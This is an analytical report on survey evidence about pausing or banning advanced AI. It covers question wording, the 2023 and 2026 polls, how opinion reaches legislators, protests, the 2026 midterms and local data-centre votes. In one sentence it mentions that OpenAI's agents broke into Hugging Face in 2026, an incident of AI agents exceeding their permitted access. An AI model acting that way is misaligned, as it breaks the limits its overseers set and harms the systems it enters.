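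International surveys have mostly measured feelings about AI rather than support for policies. Pew's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) covered 25 countries. In the median country, 34% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI, while 16% were more excited. The share who were more concerned was highest in the United States and Italy, at 50%, and among the lowest in South Korea, at 16%. American polls about a pause may therefore overstate how much support it would have elsewhere.

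Pew's survey did not cover China, but surveys by the polling company Ipsos have. In 2024, 83% of Ipsos's Chinese respondents thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans, according to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*. The Chinese sample was more urban and educated than the country as a whole, and people there may be careful about criticising a technology their government promotes. Still, the result gives no sign that the Chinese public is pressing Beijing to stop AI development. If China joined a pause, it would probably be because its leaders themselves feared superintelligence.

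### Jobs, extinction and the reasons people give

Many Americans fear both losing their jobs to AI and AI turning on humanity, and a survey question about slowing AI down cannot show which fear is behind an answer. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, mentioned *The Terminator* when he spoke to the Associated Press about AI, but said his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks.

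When pollsters ask about each danger separately, far more people see a high risk of job losses than of extinction. In the ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll that The Pulse of NH reported in October 2026, 65% saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs and 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. Hacking was the most common concern, at 73%. The extinction figure is still striking, because it is unusual for a third of the country to consider human extinction a high risk. People can also want precautions against a disaster they think is unlikely, just as they buy insurance against fires they don't expect.

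FLI's survey gives a different impression, because its summary names replacement and extinction as the top reasons not to develop advanced AI. For superhuman AI, 66% of respondents called potential extinction a good reason not to build it, and 66% said the same of AI becoming impossible to control. But all six reasons on the list scored between 61% and 66%, so their order means little. Unemployment was not one of the six, but it was on the list for expert-level AI, where 61% called it a good reason to hold back and 64% said the same of systems pursuing their goals in harmful ways.

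In AP-NORC's survey, about 8 in 10 respondents said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Republicans and Democrats agreed on these aims, but Republicans put more weight on economic growth and competition with China, while Democrats put more on the environment.

Worry about jobs may also affect people's other views on AI. In YouGov's May poll, 74% of those who were very worried about AI replacing jobs they relied on were pessimistic about its long-term effects on society, compared with 35% of those who were not worried at all. CBS found a similar link. This does not prove that fear of unemployment causes the wider pessimism, because pessimists might expect the worst on every subject.

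The public also sees benefits in AI. Annenberg found in early 2026 that 57% expected AI to help medical research and 16% expected it to do harm there. Medical research was the only one of 13 areas in which optimists outnumbered pessimists. In FLI's survey, 83% said that curing diseases was a good reason to develop expert-level AI. Many of the same people must have wanted a pause, evidently even after hearing the argument that slowing AI down would delay cures.

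In Gallup's survey, 79% of respondents thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, and almost the same share would keep safety rules even if AI development slowed. Opponents of a pause who cite competition with China can therefore count on broad agreement that America should lead, but they cannot assume that voters will give up safety rules to achieve it.

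Voters' reasons for supporting a pause matter when legislators decide what to pass. Neither superintelligence bill would do much for Theusch. ControlAI's draft would not restrict self-driving software, and the American pause probably wouldn't cover a system that drives a truck, because training one takes too little computing power. Voters who mainly fear for their jobs might prefer retraining, unemployment insurance or limits on automation to either bill. Those measures would do little for voters who fear extinction, because they wouldn't make an uncontrollable superintelligence any safer.

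## How far the survey answers can be relied on

Most people don't consider whether governments should pause advanced AI until a pollster asks them. They usually answer within seconds, and their answers depend a good deal on how the pollster puts the question. Majorities support some kind of regulation under almost any wording, but support for a pause varies much more. In one 2026 survey, it fell from 63% to 21% when respondents were offered a different alternative to a pause.

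### How people arrive at an answer

Survey researchers, following the psychologist Roger Tourangeau, usually divide answering a question into four steps. The respondent works out what the question means, searches memory for anything relevant, forms a judgement, and fits that judgement to the available options. A respondent will probably recall a settled opinion when asked about abortion, but when asked about superintelligence may recall a film, a headline and a chatbot's recent mistake. Whichever comes to mind first will strongly influence the answer.

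Survey answers can be unreliable when the terms are unclear. In *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*, Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) report a mid-2023 survey that asked American adults when several kinds of AI would arrive, without defining them. The median answer was two years for artificial general intelligence and five for human-level AI, although the two terms mean much the same thing. In the same survey, 63% supported banning AI smarter than humans, and 72% supported banning "robot-human hybrids", which might include anyone with a computer-controlled artificial arm.

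People will even give opinions on things that don't exist. In an experiment published in 1980, the political scientist George Bishop and his colleagues asked people in Cincinnati whether Congress should repeal the fictitious Public Affairs Act of 1975, and about a third took a side.

### What pushes the numbers up or down

Some respondents agree with any statement that sounds reasonable, out of politeness or because disagreeing takes more thought. Anthis and colleagues found that 71% agreed with the statement "I support government regulation that slows down AI development", but 37% agreed when "support" was changed to "oppose". These figures add up to 108%, so at least 8% of respondents agreed with both statements, and between 34% and 63% consistently wanted slower development. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) reverses the scores on the "oppose" statement and averages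 them with the scores on the other statements, which cancels out much of the automatic agreement.

The way a question describes AI can also influence the answers. In January 2023 Monmouth University described AI to respondents as "computers that can think for themselves", and only 9% expected it to do more good than harm. Three months later the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked a similar question, and 48% did. Rethink Priorities suspected that Monmouth's description had made people imagine something hostile, but the difference may also be partly because its own survey offered more answer options.

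Before asking for a position on superhuman AI, the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, conducted by Bryson Gillette, told respondents that many researchers thought it could follow expert-level AI "within months or even weeks", that proponents expected "enormous benefits", and that critics warned of "extreme risks". This is a fair summary of the dispute, but few people would have known it beforehand. The 64% who would not build superhuman AI now therefore shows opinion among people who had just read a briefing. There is no neutral way to ask the question, because without an explanation respondents would have had to guess what superhuman AI was.

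Famous names may sway people too. In a 2023 survey in six countries by Sortlist, a company that matches businesses with marketing agencies, a quarter of respondents said they trusted the pause letter more because Elon Musk had signed it (Wodecki, 2023, *Two-thirds of the Public Want to Pause Development of AI*). People are poor judges of what influences them, so a better test would show Musk's name to a random half of the sample and compare the answers.

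Survey questions without a middle option force people to take sides. A March 2026 poll (Quinnipiac University, 2026) found that 55% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, while 34% thought it would do more good than harm. Around the same time, YouGov asked about AI's effects on people's own lives but let them answer "neither positive nor negative" or "not sure". In that poll, 28% expected negative effects, 31% expected positive ones, and 40% chose one of the other two answers. The questions are not identical, but about half of the people in Quinnipiac's 55% may have no strong feeling either way.

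Support is also higher when a question leaves out the drawbacks. GovAI, a research centre on AI policy, reports that 91% of Americans agreed in 2023 that AI "requires careful management", a statement that is hard to disagree with. In 2018, 83% agreed, and whether the statement was about AI or robots made no significant difference.

Support for a measure in polls can fall once opponents fund a campaign about its costs, as happened before California's 2012 vote on labelling genetically modified food. In September a poll found 61% in favour of compulsory labels and 25% against. Food and pesticide companies spent about $46 million on the opposing campaign, which warned of higher grocery bills, and in November 51% of voters rejected the measure. The AI industry could easily afford a campaign of that size against a pause.

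### The pause question of 2023

The best-documented tests of how question wording affects answers about a pause followed the open letter of March 2023. They are too old to measure current opinion, since they predate every incident that campaigners now cite, but they still show how much the wording matters.

YouGov (2023) first put the question to 20,810 adults on 3 April. It told them that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause because of "profound risks to society and humanity", and did not mention that anyone disagreed. After critics on social media and in the press objected to the poll, YouGov ran a split-sample test a few days later, in which 1,000 adult citizens were randomly divided into thirds and each third saw a different wording. One wording gave no arguments, one repeated the original, and one added that critics thought the letter overstated the risks and threatened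 "enormous social and economic benefits".

Rethink Priorities then reworded the question again to reduce the pressure to agree. It wrote that "some" technology leaders, rather than more than 1,000, had signed the letter, and it included the view of "other technology leaders" who disagreed. It also let people say they were neutral. Its 2,444 respondents came from Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. Rethink Priorities estimated how opinion varied with age, sex, race, income, education, party and state, and from that how the whole adult population would have answered.

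| Survey in 2023 | Arguments in the question | Support (%) | Oppose (%) | Neutral or unsure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 3 April | For a pause | 69 | 13 | 18 |
| YouGov, 7–11 April | None | 57 | 22 | 21 |
| YouGov, 7–11 April | For a pause | 61 | 19 | 20 |
| YouGov, 7–11 April | Both sides | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| Rethink Priorities, April | Both sides, toned down | 51 | 25 | 24 |
| Anthis and colleagues, May–July | For a pause | 69 | – | – |
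| Anthis and colleagues, May–July | Critics' view | 66 | – | – |

Rethink Priorities gives YouGov's range as 58–61%, a point narrower than the range in YouGov's own article. Its own survey found less support than either range shows, which it attributed to its more neutral wording. Part of the difference probably came from its neutral option, which 20% chose and YouGov had not offered. But if that option had drawn the same share of supporters and opponents, support among people who took a side would have stayed the same. It was 75% in YouGov's two-sided version and 67% in Rethink Priorities' survey, so the more neutral wording or the different sample probably mattered as well.

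YouGov's test was too small to establish its conclusion that wording had little effect. With about 333 people per version, the one-point drop when the critics' view was added could reflect a true effect anywhere from a fall of 8 points to a rise of 6. Support was 4 points higher in the version that mentioned the 1,000 technology leaders and their fears than in the plain version, but that difference could also be due to chance.

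YouGov's results changed most between two polls that both used the original wording. Support was 69% on 3 April and 61% a week later. Just before this question, YouGov had asked the first group about AI becoming more intelligent than people and the second group about nine ways humanity might end. One might have expected the second topic to increase support. News coverage of the letter was also fading, and the second poll excluded non-citizens. Nobody can say which of these differences mattered most.

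Rethink Priorities also found that worry about AI was shallow. YouGov had found 46% of Americans at least somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. But when Rethink Priorities asked people to pick the most likely cause of extinction, 4% picked AI and 42% picked nuclear war. In addition, 72% said they worried about AI's effects only a little or not at all in daily life. People can be sincerely concerned about AI when asked about it and still rank it far below other dangers.

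### The AI Policy Institute's survey of June 2026

The AI Policy Institute questioned 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. For the main questions, it asked voters to choose between two policies. The institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the full wording.

| Choice | First option (%) | Second option (%) | Not sure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
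| Required guardrails or no regulation | 78 | 8 | 14 |
| Required guardrails or a ban | 66 | 21 | 13 |
| A ban or no regulation | 63 | 17 | 19 |

The AI Policy Institute concluded that most voters want measures for deploying AI safely, and prefer them to an outright ban or a hands-off policy. The institute also campaigns for such measures. Its *New Polling*, on an earlier survey, quotes a lobbyist from the AI Policy Network saying "we need AI legislation now". This advocacy is a reason to read the survey questions closely, and the institute has published them all.

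The survey's "ban" was a pause that would have made it illegal "for the time being" to build systems more powerful than today's, until research proved that they would be safe. Both questions described it in nearly identical words, so the 42-point difference in support came almost entirely from the alternative offered. The alternative also affected answers about data centres. 57% chose no new data centres in their community when the other option was data centres with no AI rules, but only 38% did when it was data centres with guardrails.

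### How 65% and 30% can both be accurate

This can happen without anybody changing their mind, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a country is choosing between a pause, regulation without a pause, and no new rules, and its voters rank them as follows.

| Share of voters | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Pause | Regulation | No new rules |
| 35% | Regulation | Pause | No new rules |
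| 15% | Regulation | No new rules | Pause |
| 20% | No new rules | Regulation | Pause |

Suppose two pollsters survey the same voters. The first asks only whether they support a pause. Most will compare a pause with carrying on as before, so everyone who ranks a pause above no new rules says yes. That is 65% of voters, made up of the 30% who like a pause best and the 35% who prefer regulation but would choose a pause over no new rules. The second pollster offers all three policies, and 50% choose regulation, 30% a pause and 20% no new rules.

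The difference is the 35% who would rather have regulation but would take a pause over nothing. Campaigners can truthfully say that two-thirds of the country supports a pause, and opponents that 70% want something else. The 65% figure is more useful to a legislator choosing between a pause and no law, while the 30% figure is more useful if a serious regulatory bill is available.

### Doubts about the institute's result

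The AI Policy Institute found that voters prefer guardrails to a ban, but the question was worded as if the guardrails would work, which is the main point in dispute. It said they would have to keep AI under human control and stop people from using it to make biological weapons. Hardly anyone would want a pause if guardrails could reliably do that, and campaigners want one because they think nobody knows how to do it.

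The ban was also very broad, covering every system more powerful than those of June 2026, including ones nowhere near superintelligence. In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans "until they can demonstrate they can control them", a position close to that of the Statement on Superintelligence. So at least 61% agreed with that but did not choose the ban. Those answers can be consistent, since someone can want a halt at the superhuman level and not before. The 21% who chose the ban are therefore poor evidence of how many people support the narrower bans that Miotti and others want.

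Everybody in the survey was apparently asked first to choose between guardrails and no regulation. A voter who had just chosen guardrails may have chosen them again in the later question to be consistent.

The AI Policy Institute says that support for federal oversight held up when it changed the wording, ranging from 59% to 78% across eight versions, but those versions described different policies. Support was 59% for government testing of AI models for national security risks and 78% for mandatory safety measures. The institute mentions split-sample experiments, but its published results don't identify random groups for any of these questions. The results show that several kinds of oversight are popular, but not how much the wording affected support.

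The most quotable result was that 86% agreed there should be a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful AI systems, while 6% disagreed. Democrats and Republicans were only five points apart. Unlike the questions on specific bills, this one included no opposing argument, and it asked people to agree or disagree, the format most open to automatic agreement. It also did not define the switch. The institute's report lists possibilities ranging from controls on chips to cutting a data centre's power, and many who agreed might change their minds about a switch that could also take down a hospital's computers. Still, automatic agreement would have to be enormous to hide a majority against the idea, so legislators can safely conclude that the public likes the principle.

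### What the margin of error leaves out

Pollsters publish a margin of error that tells readers how far chance alone could have moved the result. For a random sample of *n* people, of whom a share *p* give some answer, it is

margin = 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

A poll of 1,000 people that splits evenly has a margin of error of 3.1 percentage points. If 65% of the whole country supports a pause, a poll of that size will usually find between 62% and 68%. This calculation assumes that everyone in the country had the same chance of being asked and that everyone who was asked responded.

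Real polls don't get a purely random sample, so they use weighting, which counts some respondents more heavily to make the sample resemble the population. Weighting makes the result less precise. The Annenberg Public Policy Center reports a design effect of 1.67 for its summer 2026 survey, which means its 1,320 respondents gave about as much precision as 790 chosen purely at random. Judging by its margin of error of 4.2 points, the AI Policy Institute's poll of 1,007 voters was about as precise as a random sample of 540.

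A poll's published margin of error does not cover the effects of question wording, question order or the answer options. In the invented example, the gap between the two polls was 35 points, more than ten times the margin, and interviewing a million people would not have narrowed it. In a note that Balara reprints, Fox News's pollsters say that wording and order can influence results, but nobody can say in advance by how much.

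The margin of error also doesn't account for the kind of person who joins an online panel. When the Pew Research Center asked people on such panels whether they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine, 12% of those under 30 said yes. Pollsters use attention checks to catch careless answers, but the political scientist Sean Westwood showed in 2025 that an AI agent could pass 99.8% of them. The AI Policy Institute used panels of this type. In 2023 it had YouGov repeat some of its questions on another panel, and the results were similar. Because the wording was the same, this tested only the sample.

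Two careful pollsters can get results that differ by far more than their margins of error. Monmouth found in January 2023 that 55% of Americans favoured a federal agency to regulate AI in the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Rethink Priorities asked a very similarly worded question in April and found 70% in favour. OpenAI released GPT-4 between the two polls, so some of the 15-point gap may be a real change in opinion, but probably not all of it.

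### China, costs and time to think

Opponents of a pause would most like to know how support for it changes when the question mentions China. The AI Policy Institute asked a similar question about shared international safety standards, warning that they could slow America down while "adversaries like China continue developing AI without restrictions". Support was 55%, with 26% against. Every respondent saw the warning, so the result can't show how much it changed support. A proper test would ask about a pause and show the warning to only half of the respondents.

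The institute's questions on specific measures included critics' arguments about red tape and slower innovation, and majorities still supported regulation. But these are mild objections. None of the questions included the argument that a pause might delay a cancer treatment by two years or reduce the value of voters' pensions, as an opposing campaign surely would.

The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland gives respondents a short briefing and the arguments on each side before asking for a decision. In the summer of 2025, it used this method to ask 1,202 adults about five proposals before Congress for regulating AI. Many found the argument that regulation could harm innovation convincing, but majorities of both parties backed all five proposals. This is good evidence that support for regulation is not just a reflex, but it does not necessarily apply to support for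 a halt.

Another approach is the conjoint experiment, in which respondents compare packages of rules whose details vary at random. Researchers can then estimate how much each detail raises or lowers a package's appeal. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used this method in seven countries. A similar experiment on a pause could vary its length, its cost and whether China takes part, and show which matters most to voters.

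Deliberative polls give respondents the most opportunity to learn about a subject. The organisers question a representative group, let them discuss the subject for a day or more with balanced materials and experts to consult, and then ask the same questions again. Stanford University and Meta held one in 2023 with 1,545 people from four countries, on how AI chatbots should behave. In 2024 a citizens' panel of 60 Belgians chosen by lottery spent three weekends drawing up recommendations on AI. Such events show what people might think if they had time to learn about a subject, rather than what they think now. A legislator who wants to know whether a pause would stay popular through a long public argument would learn more from such an event than from another telephone poll.

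### Whether arguments about extinction change minds

Campaigners believe that people become more worried once they hear the case. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) tested this at a March 2026 Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, with a talk, a two-sided conversation and a question session. The 89 people who completed surveys before and after the event estimated the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment. Their median estimate rose from 50% to 70%.

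Respondents with little prior familiarity with the subject changed their estimates most, with 60% raising them and none lowering them. Among self-described experts, none raised their estimates and 20% lowered them. This fits García Martínez's experience of briefing legislators who know little about AI, but it also suggests that the arguments work best on people who haven't yet heard the counterarguments.

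The audience had chosen to attend, and their median estimate of the risk was already 50%. There was no comparison group, and people who have just heard a talk about extinction may feel differently a few days later. Agreement that reducing the risk should be a global priority started at 93%, which left little room for an increase, and rose to 96%.

A much larger study, published in 2025, did use random assignment. In three experiments with 10,800 participants, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed people headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about it without reducing their worry about immediate harms such as bias. So arguments about extinction do change opinion, at least for a few minutes. But the experiments measured concern, and a person who becomes more concerned may still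 prefer strict regulation to a pause.

In 2018 Alexander Coppock, Emily Ekins and David Kirby reported that newspaper opinion articles on other subjects shifted readers' views, and that roughly half of the shift remained after ten days. If arguments about AI fade at a similar rate, some of the effect of a single talk or advertisement would last, but campaigners would have to keep repeating their case while opponents argued against it.

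### Which findings survive a change of wording

Support for binding rules on the most powerful AI is the most reliable result. It held in both parties, whether or not pollsters presented opposing arguments, and whether they offered one policy or two. When the AI Policy Institute asked people to choose between policies on AI itself, "no regulation" never got more than 17%. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* also found substantial agreement in all seven countries it covered that AI requires regulation. Agreement was highest in China, Britain and the United States and lowest in India and South Africa.

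The surveys are also fairly reliable evidence that more Americans favour a pause than oppose one when the alternative is to do nothing. Supporters outnumbered opponents by at least two to one in every version that YouGov and Rethink Priorities tried in 2023, and the institute's temporary ban beat no regulation by more than three to one in 2026. The surveys are not reliable evidence of how large the majority is, because support ranged from 51% to 69% within a single month of 2023. A claim that support has risen or fallen by five points therefore means little unless the same pollster asked the same question at the same point in the survey.

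There is no good evidence that most people would choose a pause over strict regulation, and the one direct comparison points strongly the other way, with only 21% choosing a pause. That comparison favoured guardrails. A fairer one would tell respondents that experts disagree about whether guardrails can work, which might well double support for a pause but still leave it short of a majority. Support for a permanent ban is even less certain, because the 68% support for the Sanders bill covered a pause as well.

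## How public opinion reaches legislators

Policies that most people support in polls often fail to become law. In April 2013, about nine in ten Americans wanted background checks on all gun buyers. A bill to extend the checks to many private sales failed in the Senate that month, with 54 of the 60 votes it needed. In *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips compared 39 policies with public opinion in every American state. State law matched what the majority wanted only about half the time, though it matched more often on issues that got a lot of public attention.

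That attention is what political scientists call salience: how much an issue matters to people when they vote, as distinct from which side they favour. A legislator thinking about the next election cares less about how many people support a pause than about how many would change their vote over it:

net votes gained = (share for × share of them who would switch) − (share against × share of them who would switch)

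Suppose 65% of a district supports a pause and 20% opposes it, but only 1% of supporters would switch their vote over the issue, compared with 5% of opponents. A legislator who backs the pause gains 0.65% of the vote and loses 1%, and so does better by siding with the minority.

Those numbers are invented, and on AI the strong feelings seem to be on the other side, among supporters of a pause. Verasight's 2025 survey found far more strong supporters than strong opponents. The most determined opponents are companies and donors. Campaigners therefore have more reason to fear that hardly anyone will reward a legislator for backing a pause than that voters will punish the legislator for it.

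### Where AI ranks

When people have to name one issue, AI is nowhere near the top. The AP Voter Poll surveyed about 80,000 voters in all 50 states for the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, and most named the economy or the state of democracy as the top issue facing the country, according to Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026). When voters in a CBS News exit poll (2026) picked their most important issue from a list, the economy again came first and the state of democracy second. In a Gallup survey shortly before the election, voters' top priorities were the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran, according to Saad's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (2026).

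In NBC's exit poll, by contrast, 56% of voters said that AI and data centres were a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*. MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress* reports that the figure was 65% among Democrats and 39% among Republicans.

The two kinds of result are compatible because voters can call as many issues as they like a major factor. Most voters counted AI or data centres among theirs, but few ranked them first. CBS also asked about major factors, and AI data centres were one for over half of voters, while the cost of living and government corruption were each one for about nine in ten.

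NBC also combined AI and data centres in one question. A voter angry about an electricity bill, a voter who wants more data centres and a voter who expects superintelligence to kill everybody would all give the same answer. Lau and colleagues write that voters "appear to have handed lawmakers a mandate to address AI policy". The exit poll supports a mandate to do something about AI, but it doesn't show what voters want done.

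### Emails and phone calls

lgonza credits more than 10,000 emails from ControlAI's British subscribers with about five to ten sign-ups to the campaign's statement, or roughly one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. The estimate comes from people close to the campaign and is necessarily rough, since no one can be sure which legislators would have signed anyway.

Field experiments have found much bigger effects. Daniel Bergan's *Does Grassroots Lobbying Work?* (2009) studied a campaign for a smoke-free workplace bill in New Hampshire, in which supporters emailed a randomly chosen group of state legislators. The emails raised the share voting for the bill by about 20 percentage points, though with a wide margin of uncertainty. *Call Your Legislator* (2015), by Bergan and Richard Cole, reported a similar experiment in Michigan, using phone calls about a bill against bullying in schools. Legislators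 whose constituents called were about 12 percentage points more likely to vote for it.

If ControlAI's emails had reached all 650 MPs and worked as well as the Michigan calls, they would have produced about 78 signatures from MPs alone. There are several likely reasons they didn't. A New Hampshire representative has around 3,000 constituents and almost no staff, and may therefore read every message and know some of the senders. An MP has more than twenty times as many constituents. A member of the US House has about 760,000, and has staff who log messages by subject. ControlAI also supplies the wording of its emails, and congressional staff have told the Congressional Management Foundation, a non-profit that studies Congress, that form messages influence their bosses much less than personal ones.

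The bills in both experiments were also heading for a vote, so each legislator had to decide whether to support them. Someone who emails about a ban stuck in committee is asking for something the legislator cannot yet deliver.

The number of messages MPs receive may matter too. Around 200,000 people wrote to their MPs during Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, about 300 for each MP, and the government announced a climate bill 18 months after the campaign began. Even if all of ControlAI's 10,000 emails had gone to MPs, and none to peers or journalists, each MP would have received about 15 on average. But a coalition of more than 100 organisations also backed the Big Ask, and most politicians already accepted that climate change was real, so the bill can't be credited to the letters alone.

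### What legislators think their voters want

Legislators respond to what they believe the public thinks, and they are often wrong. In *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (2018), David Broockman and Christopher Skovron asked 3,765 American state politicians what share of their constituents supported various policies, then compared the guesses with estimates from large surveys. Politicians in both parties thought their constituents were considerably more conservative than those constituents actually were, and Republicans were further off. Broockman and Skovron suspect this is partly because Republican citizens had been especially likely to contact their legislators.

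Congressional staff make similar mistakes. Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes surveyed about 100 senior aides in 2016 for *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (2019). The aides misjudged opinion in their own districts and states, and those who relied more on business and conservative groups for information misjudged it more. The sample was small because most invited aides did not reply, but the finding still matters for a campaign that mostly meets staff in Washington, where AI companies employ hundreds of lobbyists.

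Neither study asked about AI. Support for a pause divides the parties much less than the issues the studies covered, such as healthcare, so it would be rash to assume that legislators underestimate it. A researcher could find out cheaply by asking legislators to guess the level of public support.

Telling legislators what their constituents think sometimes changes how they vote. For *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?* (2011), Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed 10,690 people in New Mexico about the governor's spending proposals, just before a special session of the legislature. They sent a randomly chosen half of the legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the rest to vote as their constituents wanted.

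Joshua Kalla and Ethan Porter later invited 2,346 American legislators to look up their constituents' opinions on a website, but reported in 2021 that only 11% did so. Those who looked were no better at judging local opinion afterwards. The New Mexico results were probably more useful because they arrived shortly before a vote on a question the legislators had little other information about.

Campaigners for a pause usually show legislators national polls, so an MP can still think that local voters are different. The New Mexico survey had about 150 respondents for each of the 70 seats in the state's lower house, which gives a margin of error of about 8 points per seat. That is small enough to establish that 65% support is a majority. Surveying all 650 British constituencies at the same rate would take 97,500 interviews, though pollsters can make rougher local estimates by combining a smaller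 national survey with census data. Even a perfect local poll of support would not show whether anyone would vote on the issue.

### Protest

PauseAI has protested outside AI companies and international summits since 2023, usually in small numbers. In June 2025 a few dozen people gathered outside Google DeepMind's London office and accused Google of breaking a promise to governments by releasing its Gemini 2.5 Pro model before publishing proper safety information. Two months later, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter from PauseAI that made the same accusation. The protest may have helped, but the legislators could have signed the letter without knowing about it.

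Other activists have gone further. Members of Stop AI, a separate group that practises civil disobedience, have blocked the entrance to OpenAI's San Francisco offices, and police have arrested some of them. In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's office that lasted about a month. Reporters covered the strike, and Anthropic continued its work.

Nobody seems to have measured how AI protests affected public opinion or politicians' views, so the best evidence comes from protests for other causes. In *Demonstrating Power* (2017), Ruud Wouters and Stefaan Walgrave showed Belgian politicians television reports of a demonstration, varying its details at random. Large crowds and united crowds influenced the politicians most. AI protesters could show unity, but their crowds have been small so far.

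Big protests can have lasting effects. *Do Political Protests Matter?* (2013), by Andreas Madestam and colleagues, studied the rallies that the conservative Tea Party movement held across the United States on 15 April 2009. Because the weather that day was a matter of chance, the paper could compare places where rain kept people at home with places that stayed dry. In the dry places, the rallies were larger, Republicans won more votes the following year, and local members of Congress voted more conservatively. Hundreds of thousands of people attended the rallies, which also built local groups that worked on the next election, so a few dozen people protesting outside an office should expect to have much less effect.

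### The midterms of November 2026

Voters gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress from January 2027, with at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and a 56 to 44 majority in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. AI was not the main reason they won. CBS News (2026) called the election a referendum on President Trump and largely a rejection of his policies, and found that frustration with the economy had helped bring voters back to the Democrats.

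Several winning candidates campaigned on AI, mostly by attacking data centres. In Ohio the Democrat Sherrod Brown beat Senator Jon Husted by 50% to 45.1% after calling him "the face of data centers", according to FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026). Gina Hinojosa unseated Governor Greg Abbott of Texas after calling for an immediate moratorium on data centres. But Democrats were winning nearly everywhere, including where candidates hardly mentioned AI. Keith Durkin, who directs a public policy institute at Ohio Northern University, told FOX 2 Detroit that it was "difficult to draw a direct causal line to candidate losses" because voters' worries about data centres overlapped with their worries about bills and taxes.

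Few of the new members of Congress want anything like a pause. Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed of Michigan wants an independent technical agency with powers like the Food and Drug Administration's, MeriTalk reports. Manny Rutinel, a new Democratic representative from Colorado, wants companies to report serious incidents and submit to independent reviews before major releases. James Talarico, who won a Senate seat in Texas, wants tighter controls on chip exports. Jace Yarbrough, a new Republican from Texas, wants to beat China. MeriTalk lists no new member who campaigned for a ban on superintelligence.

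According to The Standard, Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona wrote on X on 4 November that Democrats' first priorities when the new Congress opens should be pausing advanced AI, regulating an industry she called "out of control", and banning superintelligence. Casar reposted it the next day with the word "Yes!" The election results hardly prompted Ansari's call, since she had been one of the original sponsors of Casar's bill in September. She does not lead a committee or subcommittee, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*. But she sits on two subcommittees of House Oversight, the committee that received the bill, so she would have some say over a hearing if the bill went back there in 2027.

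Elections also influence politicians who are thinking about the next one. In September, Sanders told candidates that they "have got to start talking about it now" (Wu, 2026, *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*). The Los Angeles Times reported that possible 2028 presidential candidates, including Governor Wes Moore of Maryland, were already rushing out AI plans. A contested primary may advance the issue more than the midterms did, because candidates who agree on most things need ways to set themselves apart. British campaigners have a longer wait, as the next general election need not take place until August 2029.

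### Votes on data centres

The clearest votes on AI-related issues were local. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), written after all the results were in, counts 41 data-centre measures in 10 states on 3 November. Voters favoured new limits or requirements in 40 of the 41.

Other tallies differ slightly. FOX 2 Detroit cites a consultancy that counted 44 successful restrictions, and Engadget's early report put the total number of measures at 45. *Election results 2026* (Chen, 2026) reports that the election website Ballotpedia counted at least 50 measures for the whole of 2026, and that 46 of the 47 decided by 4 November went against developers. That total includes earlier votes, such as one in Port Washington, Wisconsin, where 66% chose to require voter approval for large tax districts (Ballotpedia, *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*). The sources agree that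 the one exception was Harwood, a small North Dakota town that declined to require public hearings for large industrial projects.

Headlines made the data centre ballot measures sound more drastic than they were. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) found at least six places that voted for outright bans, including the Ohio cities of Urbana (76% in favour) and Hubbard (77%). Many of the other measures limited electricity use, typically to 25 megawatts, or imposed a delay of around 180 days. One Kansas measure is a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day.

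The local votes on data centres offer some encouragement to campaigners for a pause, because voters who think AI does more harm than good also tend to oppose data centres near them, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Most of the towns that voted already had a dispute under way, but opposition extends beyond them. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reports that in a national Gallup poll that spring, seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area, including 48% who strongly opposed it.

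A vote against a data centre is weak evidence of support for banning superintelligence. Jamil Davis, an organiser with Black Voters Matter, told Mother Jones that when he knocked on doors in northern Florida, people almost always brought up utility bills and data centres (*Midterm rout for data centers*, 2026). Someone with that complaint would be satisfied if the developer paid for its own power or built in the next county, but neither change would slow AI down much or reassure someone who fears extinction. A resident who loves ChatGPT could also vote against a data centre without contradiction.

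Local limits on data centres would not stop the training that the American bill would pause. A data centre just under a 25-megawatt cap could run about 18,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and reach the bill's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in 16 days. The largest training runs need far more power, but companies can look for it in places that haven't voted on limits. If enough places adopted limits, they could slow the whole industry, which is probably the most that pause campaigners can hope for from this movement.

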